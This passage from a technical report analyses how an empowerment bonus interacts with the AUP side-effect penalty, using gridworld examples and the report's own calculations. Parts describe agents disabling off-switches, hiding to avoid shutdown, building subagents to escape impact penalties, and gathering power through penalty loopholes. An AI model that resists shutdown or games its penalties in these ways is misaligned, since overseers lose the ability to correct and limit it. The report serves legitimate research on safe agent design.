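Every later state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves only the starting state, and the agent cannot change where it started. In the key example, three different behaviours therefore all total −β. An agent that takes the key gains 2.984β at once, then loses 0.016β for every further step in H, and in the long run these losses exceed the gain by exactly β. An agent that waits in L loses 0.004β per step, which also adds up to −β. An agent that walks straight into a room loses β immediately and nothing afterwards (worked here).

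*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) explains that this constant shift applies to every policy, not just the optimal ones. The theorem also covers a reward that already contains a penalty. Once the auxiliary Q-values have converged, the task reward minus the AUP penalty is an ordinary reward function, so adding the shaped bonus does not change its optimal policies. With no task reward in reach, any positive λ now deters the agent from taking the key. The agent also no longer gives up a stream of bonuses by finishing, so the upper limit on β disappears.

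But the bonus has also stopped counteracting the penalty. The agent ends up exactly as cautious as it would be without the bonus, so a designer can't use the bonus to offset AUP's excessive caution. The penalty does not cancel in the same way, because the agent is penalized again when it gives the options back. If it could put the key back for good, it would receive a penalty of 0.41λ for picking the key up and another 0.29λ for giving it up (calculated for this report).

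The shaped bonus still affects learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews a 2003 result by Wiewiora for Q-learning with a table of values. A learner that receives the shaped bonus and starts with all Q-values at zero behaves like one that receives no bonus but starts with each state's Q-values equal to its potential. In the key example, the agent would start by valuing every action in H at 4β and every action in L at β. It would favour H early on, and experience would then correct the estimates. The equivalence holds if the agent chooses actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as greedy agents do. It need not hold for neural networks. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference, measurably changed how well deep reinforcement learning worked.

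Two conditions apply in practice. First, in tasks that end, the potential of the final state should be zero. True empowerment is zero once the agent can no longer act, but a learned estimate might not be, so the designer has to set it to zero. Second, if the estimate changes during training, E(s) must come from the version in use when the agent left s, and E(s′) from the version in use when it arrived at s′. An agent that learns from stored experience can break this rule by recomputing only one of the two values.

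The guarantee also doesn't mean the agent will learn faster. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very sparse rewards, Bahrpeyma reports that earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) kept the benefit of the internal reward in that game. It uses the agent's value estimates to correct the internal reward whenever that reward would make a worse action look as good as the best one. If the task reward already includes the AUP penalty, this method too would stop the empowerment bonus from overriding the penalty.

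A designer who wants the bonus to keep some influence might leave out γ and give a bonus of β · [E(s′) − E(s)], which comes to 3β, given once, for taking the key. This does change the optimal policies, because it exceeds the potential-based version by β(1 − γ)E(s′) at each step. Apart from a constant, it is therefore the original stream multiplied by 1 − γ. The break-even ratio with the scale term falls from 1,814 to 7.3 (worked here). The designer could get the same result by keeping the original bonus and dividing β by 250, so the new form makes the weights easier to choose but doesn't change what the agent can be made to do.

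Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, use the same factor for a related bonus, which rewards the agent for remaining able to complete possible future tasks. They multiply this bonus by 1 − γ at every step before the end and by 1 at the end. Under the same rule for empowerment, an agent that finishes with 4 bits would get a final bonus of 4β, the same discounted total it would get by waiting in that state forever. The bonus would then give it no reason to delay finishing. The designer would have to measure empowerment in the final state as if the agent could still act there, as Krakovna and colleagues do for future tasks.

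### Charging the penalty at every step

The other repair applies the penalty at every step, like the bonus, by returning to the never-acted baseline. In the key example, an agent that never acted is still in L. An agent in H therefore receives a penalty of 0.41λ and an extra bonus of 3β at every step, so the break-even ratio is 7.3 for any discount factor. The limit on β now comes from the bonus that the agent loses when it finishes. For an agent next to the goal with 1 bit of empowerment, that limit is about 1/256 instead of 1/2,060 (calculated for this report).

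With this repair, the agent keeps being penalised for good effects too, which is why the agent in Turner and colleagues' test put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Suppose the intact vase changes the auxiliary values by only 1 per cent. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.0067 per step, which adds up to about 1.7 over a long horizon, more than the reward of 1 for the rescue. Episodes in these gridworlds lasted at most 20 steps, so the total penalties were smaller, but the agent lost no reward by putting the vase back.

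In their 2018 paper on relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues ran a similar test with a reward of 50 for the rescue. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result and 0 means that the vase breaks, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with the never-acted baseline and a discounted reachability penalty scored 0. Some versions avoided the problem because they ignored changes that the agent could reverse, so they did not penalize lifting the vase. But every version that penalized gains as well as losses, as AUP does, made the agent put the vase back.

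An empowerment bonus gives the agent a weaker reason to keep the vase than to keep the key. Suppose the intact vase lets the agent reach four rooms instead of two. Keeping it earns β per step and incurs a penalty of 0.2λ, so the agent keeps it only if λ/β is below 5. It keeps the key to sixteen rooms if λ/β is below 7.3. At a ratio of 6, the agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt and keeps the key (worked here), which is the opposite of what the designer wants.

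In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues propose solving the vase problem through the task reward. If the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step while the vase is intact, rather than once for the rescue, it has no reason to put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also make it ignore bad side effects of the finished state. Many tasks have no single state that counts as finished. And an agent that keeps receiving rewards after the task is done has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. An empowerment bonus given at every step already creates this incentive.

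The designer may also want the agent to undo its effects, which is why Krakovna and colleagues prefer the never-acted baseline despite the vase. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline and a look ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. With the never-acted baseline, the penalty for the broken vase would continue if the agent left the door open, so it closes the door. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a new baseline that discourages the agent from undoing the task but lets it undo side effects.

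Under the stepwise baseline, the bonus gives the agent a reason to close the door, but not a strong enough one when the penalty is weighted heavily enough to deter it from taking the key. AUP penalizes the agent for closing the door because doing nothing would let the vase break. If the vase is again the difference between two rooms and four, closing the door adds 249β to the bonus over time and incurs a penalty of 0.2λ with the scale term. The agent therefore closes it only if λ/β is below about 1,250, whereas deterring it from taking the key requires a ratio above 1,800 (worked here).

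## How do different horizons shift the balance?

The calculations so far used one discount factor. But an agent with the combined reward looks ahead in three ways, and the designer can choose a different horizon for each.

The empowerment horizon determines which futures count towards the bonus. It can be a fixed number of steps, *n*, or a discount factor, as in the version Ji and colleagues use. The auxiliary discount determines how far ahead rewards count in the auxiliary Q-values, and therefore which changes add to the penalty. The agent's own discount sets the weight of later bonuses and penalties relative to immediate ones.

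Published work often sets these horizons equal, though they can differ. Turner and colleagues use the same γ for the auxiliary Q-values and for the agent's own, and Ji and colleagues measured empowerment and trained an agent to seek it at the same discount, 0.95 in one gridworld and 0.99 in another. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) instead give their penalty on lost reachability its own discount factor. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, do the same for empowerment and point out that this factor has a different purpose from the agent's γ. The drawback is that the agent has to learn separate value estimates for each horizon.

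When the key is offered only once, the auxiliary discount makes no difference because it cancels out of the scaled penalty. The break-even ratio of about 1,800 therefore came from the agent's own discount alone. The auxiliary discount does make a difference when the key stays available.

### A key that stays available

Suppose that rewards lie between b and c, and that the agent can go from state s to state s′ in one step, and back again in one step, with certainty. Turner and colleagues prove that

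|POWER(s) − POWER(s′)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ).

An agent in s can always go to s′ first, so starting in s instead of s′ delays it by at most one step. POWER is an average over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and one step can change that average by at most a fraction 1 − γ of the range of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.996, the change is at most 0.004.

The key in Ji and colleagues' gridworld meets the theorem's condition exactly, because the agent can put the key down on the square where it picked it up. At their discount of 0.99, holding the key on that square changes POWER by at most 0.01. In the simpler example of L and H, the agent cannot give the key back. But the limit on a gain in POWER depends only on the path from L to H, so H still has at most 0.004 more POWER than L if the key stays available.

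The penalty follows from the same reasoning. For a given auxiliary function, let m₂ be the reward in the better of the two original rooms and m₁₆ the reward in the best of all sixteen. Taking the key now has a Q-value of m₁₆ × γ²/(1 − γ). After a no-op, the agent can either enter one of the original rooms or take the key one step late, so the Q-value of the no-op is the larger of m₂ and γm₁₆, again times γ²/(1 − γ). Over uniform rewards, the difference between the two Q-values averages

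(14/51) × (1 − γ³) × γ²/(1 − γ).

Dividing by the average Q-value of the no-op gives a penalty of about 0.0035λ at γ = 0.996 (calculated for this report). The penalty for the key offered only once was 0.41λ, more than a hundred times as large, although both keys open the same rooms.

One-step empowerment rises from 1 bit to 4 bits in either case, because an agent in L cannot reach any of the fourteen new rooms in one step. The table gives the break-even ratios for the available key with one-step empowerment, again comparing an agent that waits in H forever with one that waits in L forever. All figures were calculated for this report.

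| Auxiliary discount | Penalty for taking the key | Break-even λ/β, agent's own discount 0.9 | Break-even λ/β, agent's own discount 0.996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34λ | 79 | 2,180 |
| 0.9 | 0.086λ | 315 | 8,700 |
| 0.996 | 0.0035λ | 7,700 | 214,000 |

Lengthening either horizon favours the bonus. A longer auxiliary horizon shrinks the penalty, because a delay of one step matters less, and a longer horizon for the agent lets it accumulate more bonuses. With both discounts at 0.996, a designer would need β below about 1/214,000 to deter the agent from taking the key, since λ has to stay below 1 for the agent to finish its task, so in practice the penalty has no effect here.

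When empowerment is measured over two steps, the agent already has 4 bits in L, the same as in H, because it can take the key and then enter any of the sixteen rooms. The bonus no longer favours taking the key, and any positive λ deters the agent. If the key is offered only once, letting the offer lapse still reduces two-step empowerment to 1 bit, so the agent still has a reason to take the key. With a two-step horizon, the bonus therefore depends, like the penalty, on whether the agent would lose the option by waiting.

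### Cheap options, one after another

A designer may be happy to let the agent gain options that it could have had at any time. An agent exploring with a sparse task reward needs to pick up tools, open drawers and enter new rooms, and it would learn nothing if a penalty treated each of these actions as a lasting gain in power. If the agent can also put the tool back and close the drawer, it leaves little for anyone to correct.

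The problem is that the gains can accumulate. If auxiliary rewards are never negative and waiting leaves an action available, the no-op's Q-value is at least γ times the action's. For an action that only adds options, the scaled penalty is therefore at most λ(1 − γ)/γ, or 0.00402λ at γ = 0.996, however much the agent gains. Suppose the agent finds twenty keys in succession, each of which doubles the number of rooms it can enter and stays available until taken. The number of rooms grows from two to about two million, and the agent's one-step empowerment rises by 20 bits. The total penalty is at most 0.08λ, a fifth of the penalty for the single key that was available only once (calculated for this report).

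The stepwise baseline makes this possible because each key becomes part of the baseline once the agent has it. An agent that can request access to another computer at any time would incur almost no penalty for each request, and could end up with access to thousands. The calculation also leaves out effects on other people. If the agent takes a tool it could have taken a moment later, its own prospects hardly change, but someone else may have to work without the tool.

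Whether a designer should tolerate lightly penalized option-seeking therefore depends on who can reverse it. A collection of keys gives the agent little lasting power if people can take them back at any time. But if each key makes the next harder to take back, the agent can incur the same small penalties and reach a position that the designer would have wanted to prevent.

### Gains that lie far ahead

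In the opposite mismatch, the empowerment horizon is long and the auxiliary horizon is short. An effect *d* steps away is weighted by about γᵈ in a Q-value. At ten steps, this weight is 0.96 for γ = 0.996 but only 0.001 for γ = 0.5. Empowerment over *n* steps has no such discount, so every room reachable within *n* steps counts equally.

Suppose the key is again on offer only once, but the fourteen new rooms lie an extra ten steps away, along a corridor that has no reward of its own. The original two rooms are still next door. Twelve-step empowerment, counting only rooms, is 3 bits higher with the key than without it. For an auxiliary function to register the key, however, the best distant room has to beat the better of the two nearby ones even after discounting. With uniform rewards, this makes the penalty fall with the cube of the discount:

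penalty = 0.41λ × γ³⁰.

At γ = 0.996, the penalty is 0.37λ, not much less than before. At 0.9 it is 0.017λ, and at 0.5 it is less than a billionth of λ (calculated here). At these two lower values, the agent gets the whole bonus for the distant rooms with practically no penalty. The rooms would affect the penalty only as the agent walked towards them, and by then the baseline would include having the key. The agent also doesn't need to walk there to get the bonus, since it can stay where it is and keep its options open.

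So a designer cannot correct for the available key by shortening the auxiliary horizon. A shorter horizon raises the penalty for nearby options that are always available, but removes it for distant ones that the agent can get only now.

Empowerment with a short horizon ignores features of the world that lie beyond that horizon. In the maze that Salge and colleagues describe, one-step empowerment depends only on the walls right next to the agent. An agent locked in a room whose walls are one step further away has the same one-step empowerment as an agent in an open field. They also mention a study of a world with a pushable box, in which the box did not affect empowerment until it came within the agent's horizon.

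### When the bonus goes flat

Very long horizons have the opposite problem, because empowerment can become the same everywhere. With five-step empowerment, squares in the same maze range from 3.46 to 5.52 bits (about 11 to 46 reachable squares). Over 100 steps, the agent can get from any of the 100 squares to any other, so every square has log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another.

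Schneider and colleagues computed empowerment over 1, 3, 5 and 32 steps in a deterministic gridworld, and the 32-step map was mostly uniform. They then trained agents to seek empowerment before giving them the task of reaching a particular square, and repeated this for every possible goal. With REINFORCE, a basic learning method, this initial training helped less when the empowerment horizon was very short or too long. The best horizon, *n*, depends on the environment, so they propose summing empowerment over every horizon, with the weight multiplied by 0.95 for each additional step. Their results depended on *n* when they used a single horizon, but hardly at all on the weighting factor when they used the sum.

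This sum keeps the bonus from going flat, but it also brings back the incentive to take the available key, because it includes one-step empowerment, which is 3 bits higher in H than in L. Empowerment over two or more steps is the same in both. The weights also add up to about 20 over a long episode, so switching from a single horizon to the sum without changing β multiplies a typical bonus by up to 20 (worked here).

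At long horizons, empowerment becomes equal across all states only if the agent can reach every state from every other. Otherwise, the differences that the agent can't make up by moving around remain. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives a small example of a state that the agent can never leave, where empowerment is zero at every horizon. The rooms in the key example are states of this kind. However long the horizon, empowerment in a room is 0 bits, and an agent that let a one-time offer of the key lapse has fewer bits than one that took it.

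Long horizons also narrow penalties to irreversible changes. Krakovna and colleagues show that a penalty on being unable to return to the baseline state covers only irreversible changes if it is undiscounted, but also covers reversible ones if it is discounted. The POWER theorem is consistent with this, since its bound on how much a reversible move can change POWER shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. If both terms have long horizons, the bonus and penalty apply to much the same changes, and the balance depends on their weights. If one horizon is long and the other short, only one term applies to some classes of changes.

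A flat bonus still affects when the agent chooses to stop. In the 100-square maze, the bonus is 6.64β per step everywhere, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one square to another. But at γ = 0.996, an agent next to its goal could collect about 1,650β more by never finishing (calculated for this report).

Between the extremes, the horizon determines which places the agent prefers. Ji and colleagues computed empowerment in 8 × 8 grids with walls and narrow openings, using discounts of 0.5 (a horizon of about 2 steps) and 0.95 (about 20 steps). At 0.5, empowerment was highest at the central door in one grid but in the middle of each side of the room in the other. At 0.95, the high values followed the position of the door. An agent in a doorway can quickly reach either side, and over a long horizon its choice of side makes a large difference to where it ends up.

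An AUP penalty would do little to keep an agent out of the doorway. If the agent can undo a move in one step, the move changes its attainable utility under any reward function between 0 and 1 by at most 1, whatever the discount. At γ = 0.996, attainable utility is typically in the hundreds, so after scaling the penalty is around 0.004λ per step (worked here). An agent with a long-horizon bonus could walk to the door and stay there with almost no penalty, even if people needed to get through.

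### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested how the discount factor affects the penalty in practice. Their five gridworlds each contain one side effect that the agent should avoid:

- pushing a crate into a corner, where it stays for good
- bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth
- disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps
- rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back
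- blocking a pallet on its way to a person

The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. It earns 1 for reaching the goal or, in the fourth gridworld, for rescuing the vase. The experimenters also deduct 2 for the side effect, but the agent never observes this deduction. An agent that succeeds without the side effect therefore scores 1, one that succeeds but causes the side effect scores −1, and one that does nothing scores 0. In the off-switch world, 0 is the best possible score because the agent cannot reach the goal in time without disabling the switch.

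Each agent learned from 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps. It acted at random for the first 4,000, then took the action with the highest Q-value four times out of five. Turner and his co-authors varied γ, λ and the number of auxiliary functions around their defaults, using the simple one-step penalty, and averaged the agent's learning curves over 50 trials.

Low values of γ reportedly produced a substantial penalty on movement. The auxiliary functions give every square its own random reward, so when the agent looks only a step or two ahead, its auxiliary values depend heavily on which squares are next to it. The POWER theorem gives a sense of the size of this effect. Neighbouring squares differ in POWER by at most 0.004 at γ = 0.996, but can differ by up to 0.5 at γ = 0.5. With λ = 0.67, the agent keeps only 0.33 of the reward for reaching the goal. If the scaled penalty for an ordinary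 move were 0.1λ, this report calculates that five moves would cancel that remaining reward.

In the crate world, the agent did best at γ of about 0.996. Values closer to 1 made the auxiliary Q-values harder to learn, and performance fell. The optimum fits the length of the episodes. A reward 20 steps away keeps 92 per cent of its value at γ = 0.996 but only 12 per cent at γ = 0.9, so at the higher γ the agent's distance from a square it can reach hardly matters.

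The sweep used the same γ for the auxiliary Q-values and the agent's own, so it does not show the effect of setting horizons separately. Lowering γ also made the agent discount the goal reward more heavily. The explanation in terms of movement is convincing because it follows from the arithmetic, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of movement. None of the agents received an empowerment bonus.

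In a second experiment, every agent except the one-step AUP agent and an ordinary Q-learner with no penalty had a perfect model of the environment and planned nine steps ahead. The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with look-ahead | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, one-step comparison | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
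| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Penalty on lost reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the off-switch world, so that is where the horizon of the comparison matters.

### The off-switch and longer comparisons

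The off-switch resembles the key that stays available, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. Turner and colleagues therefore calculate a one-step penalty of only 1 for disabling it, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250 at γ = 0.996. Even 1 seems too high, because the paper defines the auxiliary function as giving a reward of 1 in every state except shutdown. The agent therefore also earns 1 during the step it spends waiting, which should make the penalty zero.

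After scaling, the penalty for disabling the switch is at most 0.004λ. With λ = 0.67, the agent disables the switch and goes on to the goal, which is still worth 0.33. In the experiments, the one-step agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those values it no longer had any reason to reach the goal.

The planning agents used the longer comparison, in which the agent does nothing until step 9 in both branches. In one branch the agent has disabled the switch and is still on, while in the other it has been off for several steps and every auxiliary Q-value is zero. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore about λ instead of 0.004λ. Disabling the switch and reaching the goal gives a total reward of 1 − 2λ, which is −0.34 at the default λ, so the agent lets itself be shut down. It would disable the switch if λ were below about one half, a threshold calculated for this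 report that ignores the small penalties for ordinary moves.

An empowerment bonus gives the agent more reason to disable the off switch, because it can then go on collecting bonuses. With only 1 bit of empowerment, staying on is worth about 248β. Even with the longer comparison, the agent disables the switch if λ/β is below about 250. With the one-step comparison and the published penalty of 1, λ/β would have to exceed 62,000 to prevent this, and if the penalty is really zero, no ratio is high enough (calculated here).

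The length of the comparison window made little difference in the gridworlds, as long as it covered the relevant events. But *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an agent's effects, points out that an impact delayed until after the window is not penalized. Suppose the key stays available for 20 steps and then disappears. An agent that does nothing for nine steps can still take it, so the penalty for taking it now is only 0.0035λ. If the agent waits until the last moment, the penalty is 0.41λ, so it has a reason to take the key early, before it has any use for it.

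Krakovna and colleagues compare the two branches at every later step instead of over a fixed window, weighting the comparison *k* steps ahead by (1 − γ)γᵏ. At γ = 0.996, about 96 per cent of the weight falls after the first nine steps. Before scaling, the penalty for the key that disappears after 20 steps would be roughly 92 per cent of the penalty for one that disappears at once (calculated for this report), so taking it early would reduce the agent's penalty very little.

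Longer comparisons also have a drawback, because they assume that the agent does nothing after its first action. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps and, in the calculation, cannot prepare to land. The penalty then includes a fall that the agent would have prevented. They suggest calculating the effects of an action under a different policy, such as the agent's current one, while keeping inaction for the baseline. Inaction can be a poor baseline too. *Low impact agency* notes that a self-driving car entering a bend would crash if it did nothing. The empowerment bonus instead assumes that the agent will be free to use its options. Halfway through the jump, the bonus could therefore reflect everything the agent might do after landing safely, while the penalty reflected the fall.

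If the key stays available forever, changing the length of the comparison doesn't help. The agent can still take the key after doing nothing for any number of steps, so the penalty stays at 0.0035λ. Returning to the never-acted baseline would apply this penalty at every step and lower the break-even ratio from 214,000 to about 860 (calculated here), but it would give the agent a reason to undo its good effects as well. Two-step empowerment is a simpler fix because it removes the bonus for taking the key.

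## Does penalizing only gains resolve the conflict?

The bonus and the penalty oppose each other only when the agent gains options. When it loses them, both lower the reward, so the penalty on losses repeats what the bonus already does. A designer could therefore penalize only gains and rely on the bonus to discourage losses. The agent could then finish its task without a penalty, which removes the tightest limit found so far on the weights. But the penalty on gains would be no larger relative to the bonus than before, and the agent would have a new reason not to recover options it has lost.

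### Three penalties beside the same bonus

Krakovna and colleagues treat the direction of the penalty as a separate design choice. For each source of value, such as a state to reach or an auxiliary function to pursue, the agent compares the value after its action with the value in the baseline. Their own measure, relative reachability, counts only decreases. It averages how much harder each state has become to reach, over all states. AUP counts changes in both directions. Either rule works with either measure, and the AUP rule is the sum of a penalty on losses and a penalty on gains.

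Suppose an action permanently changes the agent's empowerment by *e* bits and its attainable utility by a fraction *u* of what it could attain after doing nothing. At γ = 0.996, a bit that the agent holds from the next step onwards is worth 249β. The last two columns of the table are for an agent with two rooms, β = 1/500 and λ = 4. The gain gives it four rooms, and the loss leaves it with one. All figures here are this report's own calculations.

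| Penalty on | Net reward, gain | Net reward, loss | Two rooms to four | Two rooms to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 249βe | −249βe − λu | +0.50 | −1.50 |
| Both | 249βe − λu | −249βe − λu | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Gains only | 249βe − λu | −249βe | −0.30 | −0.50 |

With a penalty on losses only, every gain in empowerment raises the reward, whatever the value of λ. This problem exists even without a bonus. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that predicts its designers will shut it down and hides. Hiding raises its auxiliary Q-values compared with being off, so a penalty on decreases does not apply. Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, in an off-switch gridworld with the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty covered only decreases, but not when it covered all differences. The result depended on shutdown ending the episode and did not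 hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent only got stuck. They also note that penalizing increases can hinder changes that people want.

With a penalty on gains only, keeping the present options is the agent's best choice if λu exceeds 249βe for every gain on offer and β is above zero. β must be above zero because nothing else discourages losses. A penalty on both gains and losses needs only the condition on gains. Under either penalty, the break-even ratio for a gain is about 1,800 for the key offered only once and 214,000 for the key that stays available.

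Penalizing only gains makes it easier for the agent to finish its task. Ending the episode takes every auxiliary Q-value to zero, which is a loss and so isn't penalized. The agent therefore receives the full reward of 1 for reaching its goal instead of 1 − λ, and λ no longer has to stay below 1. An agent next to the goal with 1 bit of empowerment finishes as long as β is below 1/249, whereas the limit with the published penalty was about 1/2,060. At β = 1/500 and λ = 4, the agent finishes its task and refuses the one-time key, because the key's bonus adds up to 1.49 and its penalty is 1.65. Each ordinary move lowers the agent's reward by at most 0.016 (calculated for this report).

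Penalizing only gains does not help with the key that stays available, because the penalty for taking it is about as small as the penalty for a move. Any λ large enough to deter the agent from taking this key could also stop it from walking to the goal.

The empowerment bonus only partly replaces the missing penalty on losses. Pushing a crate into a corner lowers empowerment only if the agent's horizon is long enough for the crate to matter. If the designer uses the shaped bonus, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged, losses carry no net penalty in the long run. If the agent permanently exchanges its two rooms for two others, its empowerment does not change. A gains-only penalty still applies to the auxiliary functions that rise in this exchange, but it is 0.2λ, half of AUP's 0.4λ (calculated for this report). If the designer averages the auxiliary functions first and penalizes only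 a rise in the average, the exchange incurs no penalty.

### Turner's route to a gains-only penalty

Turner arrived at a gains-only penalty in 2020 for a different reason. He was asking if AUP could restrain an agent far more capable than its designers, and he expected such an agent to find ways to gain power that its auxiliary goals didn't measure. Suppose the only auxiliary function rewards the agent for staying switched on. The agent might build a machine that monitors it and cuts its chance of survival back to the original level whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake. Its measured ability to survive would then stay constant while its ability to pursue its actual goal grew without limit.

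His remedy was to use the agent's own reward function as the auxiliary one. On this view, an agent gains power in order to do better at its own goal, so the penalty should measure how much better it can do at that goal. He also gave an upper bound on the penalized return. Because the penalty only subtracts from the reward, an agent can never get a higher return with it than without it, so keeping the unpenalized value down also keeps the penalized value down.

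This change required others. A Q-value includes the current step's reward, so comparing Q-values would penalize the agent simply for earning reward. Turner therefore compared only the values of the next states. The penalty then excludes anything the agent can gain in a single step, which is safe only if greedy pursuit of the reward is safe.

He also replaced the scale term. The old one divided the penalty by what the agent could attain after doing nothing, so the penalty shrank as the agent grew more powerful, even though the last gains may be the most dangerous because they may require taking power from people. The new one divides by the disadvantage of inaction, which is how much worse it is to wait one step than to act optimally. If this disadvantage is zero, the agent does nothing.

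Finally he dropped the penalty on decreases. A cautious agent often has to do less well at its goal than it could, and it should not incur a penalty for holding back or for using up an opportunity that comes only once. With V for the value of a state under the agent's own reward, the result is

P(s, a) = max[V(after a) − V(after the no-op), 0] / [V(s) − Q(s, no-op)],

where the values after an action are averages if the outcome is random.

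Turner tested penalizing only gains in the off-switch gridworld, without an empowerment bonus. With the original one-step penalty, the agent disables the switch and completes the level for λ up to 1. With the gains-only penalty, it does so only for λ up to 0.125.

The lower threshold may be less of an improvement than it looks, because the penalty also discourages harmless progress towards a goal. Consider an agent walking to a goal worth 1, with no off-switch anywhere. A step towards the goal raises V by a factor of 1/γ compared with waiting, and waiting loses a fraction 1 − γ of V. The ratio in the formula is therefore 1/γ, or 1.004, at every step except the last, which ends the episode. The agent incurs a penalty of about λ for each of these steps, so with eight of them it gives up at λ of about 0.12 (worked here). That is very close to Turner's threshold, so the agent may have left the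 switch alone because the total penalty for walking was too high, not because the penalty specifically discouraged using the switch.

This supports the proposal's critics, who objected at the time that setting the task reward directly against itself would produce an agent that either does nothing or optimizes fully, depending on λ. Turner's test was a sanity check in one small world, and he left open whether the formula favours mild policies in richer ones.

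### When the agent's own reward includes the bonus

A designer who adds an empowerment bonus has to decide whether it counts as part of the agent's "own reward" in this formula. If it doesn't, the penalty doesn't apply to the gains that the bonus encourages. Taking a key that doesn't help with the task leaves the task value unchanged, so the agent takes it and collects the extra 747β without penalty. Turner's bound also fails, because the agent can now earn more than the task reward alone allows.

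Suppose the agent's own reward is r + βE, and consider the one-time key with no task reward in reach. After taking the key, the agent can collect 4β per step forever, which is worth 1,000β. After letting the offer lapse, it can collect 250β, so the numerator is 750β. Acting optimally from L is worth 997β and waiting is worth 250β, so the divisor is 747β. The β cancels, and the penalty is 1.004λ regardless of β's value.

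For the key that stays available, the numerator shrinks to 3β, since waiting costs only one step, but the divisor shrinks with it and the penalty is again 1.004λ. This is what Turner wanted from the new divisor, and it is the clearest gain for the combined reward:

| Penalty | Break-even λ/β, key offered once | Break-even λ/β, key stays available |
|---|---|---|
| Random auxiliary functions, gains only or both | 1,814 | 214,000 |
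| Own reward including the bonus, gains only | 744 | 744 |

All figures were calculated for this report at γ = 0.996. The bonus and the penalty are now based on the same quantity, so bits no longer need to be converted to the values of random goals. Twenty keys from the long series in the previous section now incur a total penalty of about 20λ instead of 0.08λ.

But the division also caps the penalty at λ/γ, however much the agent gains, as long as the action gives up no immediate reward. The break-even ratio is therefore 248 for each bit. At λ = 1,000β, the agent refuses any key worth up to four bits and takes one worth five. It also has a reason to gather its gains into a single step, because the penalty for a twenty-bit key is no larger than for a one-bit key. A designer worried about power would want the agent to refuse the larger keys and take the smaller ones, and to have a reason to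 spread its gains out.

Leaving out the division removes the cap. The penalty for the one-time key is then 750βλ against a bonus of 747β, so any λ above 0.996 deters the agent, whatever the size of the gain. But deterring it in the case of the available key would take a λ of 249, and at that weight every step towards a goal worth 1 would incur a penalty of roughly 1 (calculated for this report).

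Even with the division, the penalty for making progress on the task remains large. If the goal is nine steps away and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment throughout, it can finish and still refuse the key only if β is below about 1/6,300. With random auxiliary functions and a gains-only penalty, the corresponding limit for the one-time key was about 1/249. Turner's version therefore handles the available key much better but the task much worse.

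### Ways around the penalty

All these penalties measure what the agent could do in future. Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, points out that the agent can therefore lower them by restricting its own future actions. In his gridworld, the agent earns a reward when any robot presses a blue button, and the penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could get a robot to a red button. The agent assembles a second robot without legs, programs it to stand still for two turns and then do what the agent would want, and attaches the legs last. The agent's own quickest route to the red button never changes, so the stepwise penalty stays at zero. From then on the agent does nothing, which by definition incurs no penalty, while the other robot is free to act.

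An agent can also use this trick without a second robot. If it blocks itself from turning as it walks, it can go straight past the red button, because it can no longer stop there. Armstrong concludes that, in general, a limit on being able to do something becomes a limit on doing it.

Penalizing only gains keeps the part of the penalty that is easier to evade. With the stepwise baseline, the trick defeats penalties on both gains and losses. With the never-acted baseline, it mostly defeats a penalty on gains, but a penalty on losses still works. If the agent gives its only legs to a robot it cannot command, its own power falls and the penalty on losses applies.

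An empowerment bonus partly counters this. To escape the penalty, the agent has to give up control of the robot, and empowerment measures only what the agent's own actions control. An independent robot therefore adds no empowerment, and the agent loses 249β for each bit of empowerment it gives up to restrain itself. The bonus gives the agent no reason to use the trick, though a large enough task reward still does.

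The bonus does give the agent a motive to exploit the loophole that led Turner to change the auxiliary function, in which the agent gains power over its own goal while the auxiliary values stay the same. A new room escapes the penalty if no auxiliary function ranks it above the agent's present rooms. For an agent with two rooms and five random functions, the chance is (2/3)⁵, or 13 per cent. In a world with a million rooms, the agent could open about 130,000 without raising any auxiliary value, and so gain 16 bits of empowerment without penalty. With thirty functions, only about five rooms would escape the penalty (calculated here). Five functions were enough in small gridworlds, but would be far too few for an agent that looks for such loopholes.

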